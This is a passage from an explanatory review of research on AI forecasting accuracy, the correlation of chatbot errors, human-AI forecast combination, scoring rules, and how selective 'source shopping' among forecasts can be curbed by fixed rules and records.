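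An AI assistant can improve a person's forecasts and still leave them worse than the AI's own. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI help did better than people without it, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. When AI was a mediocre forecaster, the improvement over unaided people mattered more. The best systems now match superforecasters, so an ordinary user who adjusts these systems' forecasts towards her own hunches or hopes will probably make them worse.

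### Whether several AIs count as several opinions

Someone who distrusts one chatbot's forecast gains little by asking two more if all three make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how similar the errors of different chatbots are. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for each of 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions with known outcomes. A model's error on a question is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

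The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Leaving out the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the average to 0.78. If three models are equally accurate and their errors correlate at 0.77, their average forecast is about as accurate as that of 1.2 independent models.

Part of this correlation comes from the outcomes, which are the same for every model. Suppose two people forecast a series of coin tosses, and each answers 50% give or take a random 10 points. Their answers are independent, but both are about 50 points too low when the coin lands heads and about 50 points too high when it lands tails, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.26 = 0.96. A high correlation can therefore mean that models share biases, or merely that nobody could have predicted the events. Spiro compares the 0.77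 with values of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people, but a fair comparison would use people's forecasts of the same 568 questions.

Models with correlated errors can still give different forecasts. The scores and correlations in Spiro's study imply that two models' probabilities for the same question typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points. Consulting all three models would barely have improved a person's accuracy, but it would have given a source shopper a wide range of forecasts to choose from. Today's models, with web search, probably differ less.

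Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. The study compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with its forecasts from February 2023 onwards, using 179 questions that were open in both periods. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts (correlation 0.20), but both the crowd and the models had also moved towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for that, the models' influence was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

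The test was weak. If the influence was real and as large as estimated, a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The three models also didn't exist in early 2023, when forecasters could consult only much cruder ones, so the study could hardly have detected people copying them. And Metaculus users are unusually good forecasters, with a Brier score of 0.084 on the full set of questions compared with 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to copy.

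Before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to overestimate the chance of "yes" on the same topics as the models did later, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what copying would produce. With only five topics, some with as few as six questions, the change could easily be due to chance. Spiro thinks the models learned existing human biases from what people had written. If so, a person who asks a chatbot to check a hunch may get the same mistake back, even if the chatbot doesn't tend to agree with users.

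### What people and AI add to each other

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI forecast if she doesn't know how good the AI is. In their model, she knows how reliable her own forecasts are and how they relate to the AI's, but she knows only the minimum degree to which the AI's forecasts follow the truth.

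If a forecaster's errors and the AI's tend to go in opposite directions, she can always improve her forecast by moving it a little towards the AI's. If they go in the same direction, agreement might only mean a shared mistake, and she can be sure of improving only if the AI's forecasts are linked strongly enough with the truth to outweigh their link with her errors. For example, if half the variation in her forecasts is noise, the minimum covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth must be more than twice the maximum covariance between her errors and the AI's. The more reliable she is, the harder this condition is to meet.

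Byun and Wilder compared 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench with GPT-5's forecasts and found a correlation of 0.963 between their errors. Combining the human and GPT-5 forecasts gave a mean squared error of 0.154, the same as the best use of the human forecasts alone. Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation to 0.498, but the error of the combined forecasts fell only to 0.153.

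The raw human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, and GPT-5's had 0.451. These figures need some caution because both are far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, which is inconsistent with the records of humans and GPT-5 elsewhere. Something about the data or the coding of outcomes may be unusual. The shared outcomes also inflate the correlation, as they do in the coin example.

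*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. On 1,610 questions from prediction markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. The system's forecasts therefore contained information that the price didn't reflect.

AI models can also forecast better after reading each other's forecasts, if the models are different enough. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models answer 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model forecast alone, read all three forecasts with their reasons, and then forecast again. The researchers took the median of each group's forecasts and measured its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome,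 so lower is better.

| Group | Before reading the others | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the first change was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and the researchers didn't adjust for having run four tests, so the evidence for a 4% improvement is moderate. The copies did not improve. For the renter, showing one company's chatbot the forecast and reasoning from another company's chatbot might help a little. Asking the same chatbot to review its own answer probably won't make it more accurate, but it will give her another forecast to choose from.

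### Combining forecasts by a rule fixed in advance

If a person chooses her sources and decides how to combine their forecasts before she sees any of them, she can't give extra weight to a forecast she likes or stop searching when she finds it. Suppose the renter decides to average Fannie Mae's 7.5%, Realtor.com's 6.9% and the chatbot's 6.5%, which gives 6.97%. If she can drop one afterwards, she can lower the average to 6.7% by finding fault with Fannie Mae.

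Simple rules for combining forecasts lose little accuracy. Alur and colleagues built a system that sends several AI agents to research each question separately, and the plain average of the agents' forecasts was hard to beat. A language model asked to read all the forecasts and weigh them on their merits did substantially worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor model that looked for points on which the agents disagreed and ran new searches to settle them worked better.

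A person could do something similar by looking up disputed facts without changing the weights. She would have to check the facts behind the forecast she likes as carefully as those behind the one she dislikes, which people tend not to do.

The same approach removes the temptation to keep asking a chatbot until it gives a more welcome answer. Alur and colleagues found that single runs of their system were unstable and that combining many was essential. A renter who decides beforehand to ask five times and average the answers avoids picking a favorite and gets a slightly more accurate forecast.

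Including every available source can produce worse forecasts than including a selected few. In Wilson's summer results, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Someone therefore has to choose which sources to include, and could choose the ones whose forecasts they prefer. Metaculus chooses its bot team by performance on questions that the professionals don't answer, so the organisers can't favour bots for their predictions on the questions that decide the result.

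The rule for combining forecasts also affects how much a biased source can sway the result. The broker in Liu and Sinchaisri's model exaggerates because his client averages the forecasts. If she took the median of several forecasts, he would gain nothing by raising one that was already above the median.

These tests are evidence that fixed rules are accurate. Nobody in them had a preferred answer, so the claim that such rules curb source shopping rests on reasoning rather than test results. People can also ignore a rule's result. The renter can calculate 6.97%, decide that this year is exceptional, and budget for 6.5%.

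### Track records and scoring

A public track record matters at an earlier stage, when people choose whom to consult. It gives them the outcome feedback that steered participants in the Oxford experiments towards accurate advisers, and they don't have to collect it themselves. A summary of accuracy also removed people's aversion to algorithms in Harvey and De Baets's experiments. Leech and Yagudin add in their IFP article that records can matter more than expertise. If people can identify the best forecaster but can't tell experts apart, they are choosing between the best forecaster and an average expert.

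Track records make it much easier to tell good sources from bad ones than to tell good sources from each other. In the spring tournament, Metaculus compared its two teams on 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero. Several systems are now level with the superforecasters on ForecastBench. A shopper could choose the forecast she likes best from among the leaders and truthfully say that it came from one of the most accurate forecasters in the world. By the earlier calculation, she would lose little accuracy, but her errors would still lean towards the outcomes she hoped for.

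Someone could also choose the ranking that favors the source she already prefers. ForecastBench publishes separate rankings for database questions and market questions, and Metaculus ranks both teams and individuals. In July, the AI forecaster Cassi was ahead of the superforecasters on market questions, but the superforecasters led overall, so she could have cited a result in favor of either AI or people.

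Scoring rules give forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, reward forecasts that are well calibrated and as definite as the evidence allows. An economist who thinks an event is 40% likely expects a Brier score of 0.24 if she says so, where lower is better. If she says 70% to please her audience, she expects 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.33. If all forecasters cared about their scores, shoppers would find fewer slanted forecasts to choose from.

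Many forecasters avoid being scored, however. Tetlock told a panel at Harvard in June 2026 that eminent forecasters have little reason to state explicit numbers, because they can at best tie with others and more often risk their status (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). They prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which he said can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. A listener can then shop within a single forecast by reading the phrase as the probability she prefers.

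A scoring rule also needs an outcome. Officials often want to know what would happen under each of two policies, but they will adopt only one, so the forecast for the other can never be scored. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI. They also make shopping hard to detect. If a minister passes over an unwelcome forecast about her rival's plan and the plan is not adopted, no outcome will show whether the forecast was right.

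Randomised trials partly get round this because they measure outcomes both with and without a policy. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and compared their forecasts with the results. GPT-6 Astra was tested on 862 results from 21 papers that appeared after its training data ended. Its mean squared error, in units of the squared standard deviation of the outcome, was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers.

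The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true result 80% of the time. These were fairly accurate, and they were wider for effects that proved harder to predict. An official choosing between a confident, welcome forecast and a cautious one could use such ranges to tell whether the confidence was justified.

### Keeping every forecast on record

The last stage of source shopping is passing a forecast on. If the renter had written down every forecast as she received it, with its source and date, her partner could see which ones she left out. An organisation can do the same by requiring its staff to record each forecast before a decision. For a chatbot's forecasts, the record would also have to include the wording of the question and the number of attempts.

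Individual forecasts are more useful for detecting source shopping than a single combined one. A report that gives a 60% chance of success looks the same whether all its authors said 60% or half said 90% and half said 30%. A minister who wanted to go ahead could quote the 60% in either case, but a record of the individual forecasts would show that in the second case half her advisers thought failure more likely. Dated numbers are also hard to reinterpret later, which matters because, as Tetlock told the Harvard panel, people have limited ability to predict but great confidence in the explanations they construct afterwards.

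The IFP article recommends that officials keep track records, state their confidence as numbers in memos and poll their colleagues anonymously. Anonymous polls don't produce individual track records, but they may be the only way to get an unwelcome forecast from someone whose boss has already announced a plan. The article gives the example of departments that fund science, which may face pressure to be overly optimistic about the projects they have chosen.

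People who can see a record of the forecasts and who check it can notice when an official cites only the convenient one, though the record doesn't stop the official from doing so. An opposition party or a journalist might check, but a voter who hears one figure on the news probably won't.

### How officials use forecasts

Officials had rival forecasts to choose from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the IFP article, US intelligence called the risk notable from early December 2021 and later very high. Metaculus users gave an invasion less than a 50% chance until mid-February, and on 18 February 2022 they put the chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv at 15%. An official who dreaded a war could have cited Metaculus as a public forecast from people with good records, and argued that independent forecasters had no government agency to defend. A record of her choice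 could not show whether she would have trusted Metaculus if the forecasts had been reversed.

Officials need explanations as well as accurate forecasts to decide what to do. According to the superforecaster Michael Story, quoted in the IFP article, Dominic Cummings said that some of the most useful material he received as the British prime minister's chief adviser during Covid-19 was explanations of how the epidemic worked, not forecasts. Explanations are harder to score than numbers, so an official who asks for one has more freedom to prefer the account that suits the policy. AI systems can now write a plausible account for almost any policy.

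At the Harvard panel, Ezra Karger, who leads ForecastBench, argued that researchers should start with the questions policymakers care about and ask how forecasts can help answer them. Tetlock found it strange to spend so much effort improving human judgement when AI might soon match or surpass the best people.

Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, wanted forecasting tools to bring officials to the point of decision, with a person responsible for what happens next. This keeps someone accountable, but it also lets that person override an unwelcome forecast. Requiring them to record the forecast and their reasons for departing from it would keep them responsible and make selective overriding easier to spot.

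The national security professionals in an experiment by Logg and colleagues gave little weight to any advice. If officials are similar, their choice between AI and human forecasts may have little effect on their decisions. Vivalt expects AI forecasts to be useful to officials who have no trial results, and getting one now takes minutes. A department could therefore describe a programme in ten slightly different ways, get a forecast of its effect from each description, and publish the largest.
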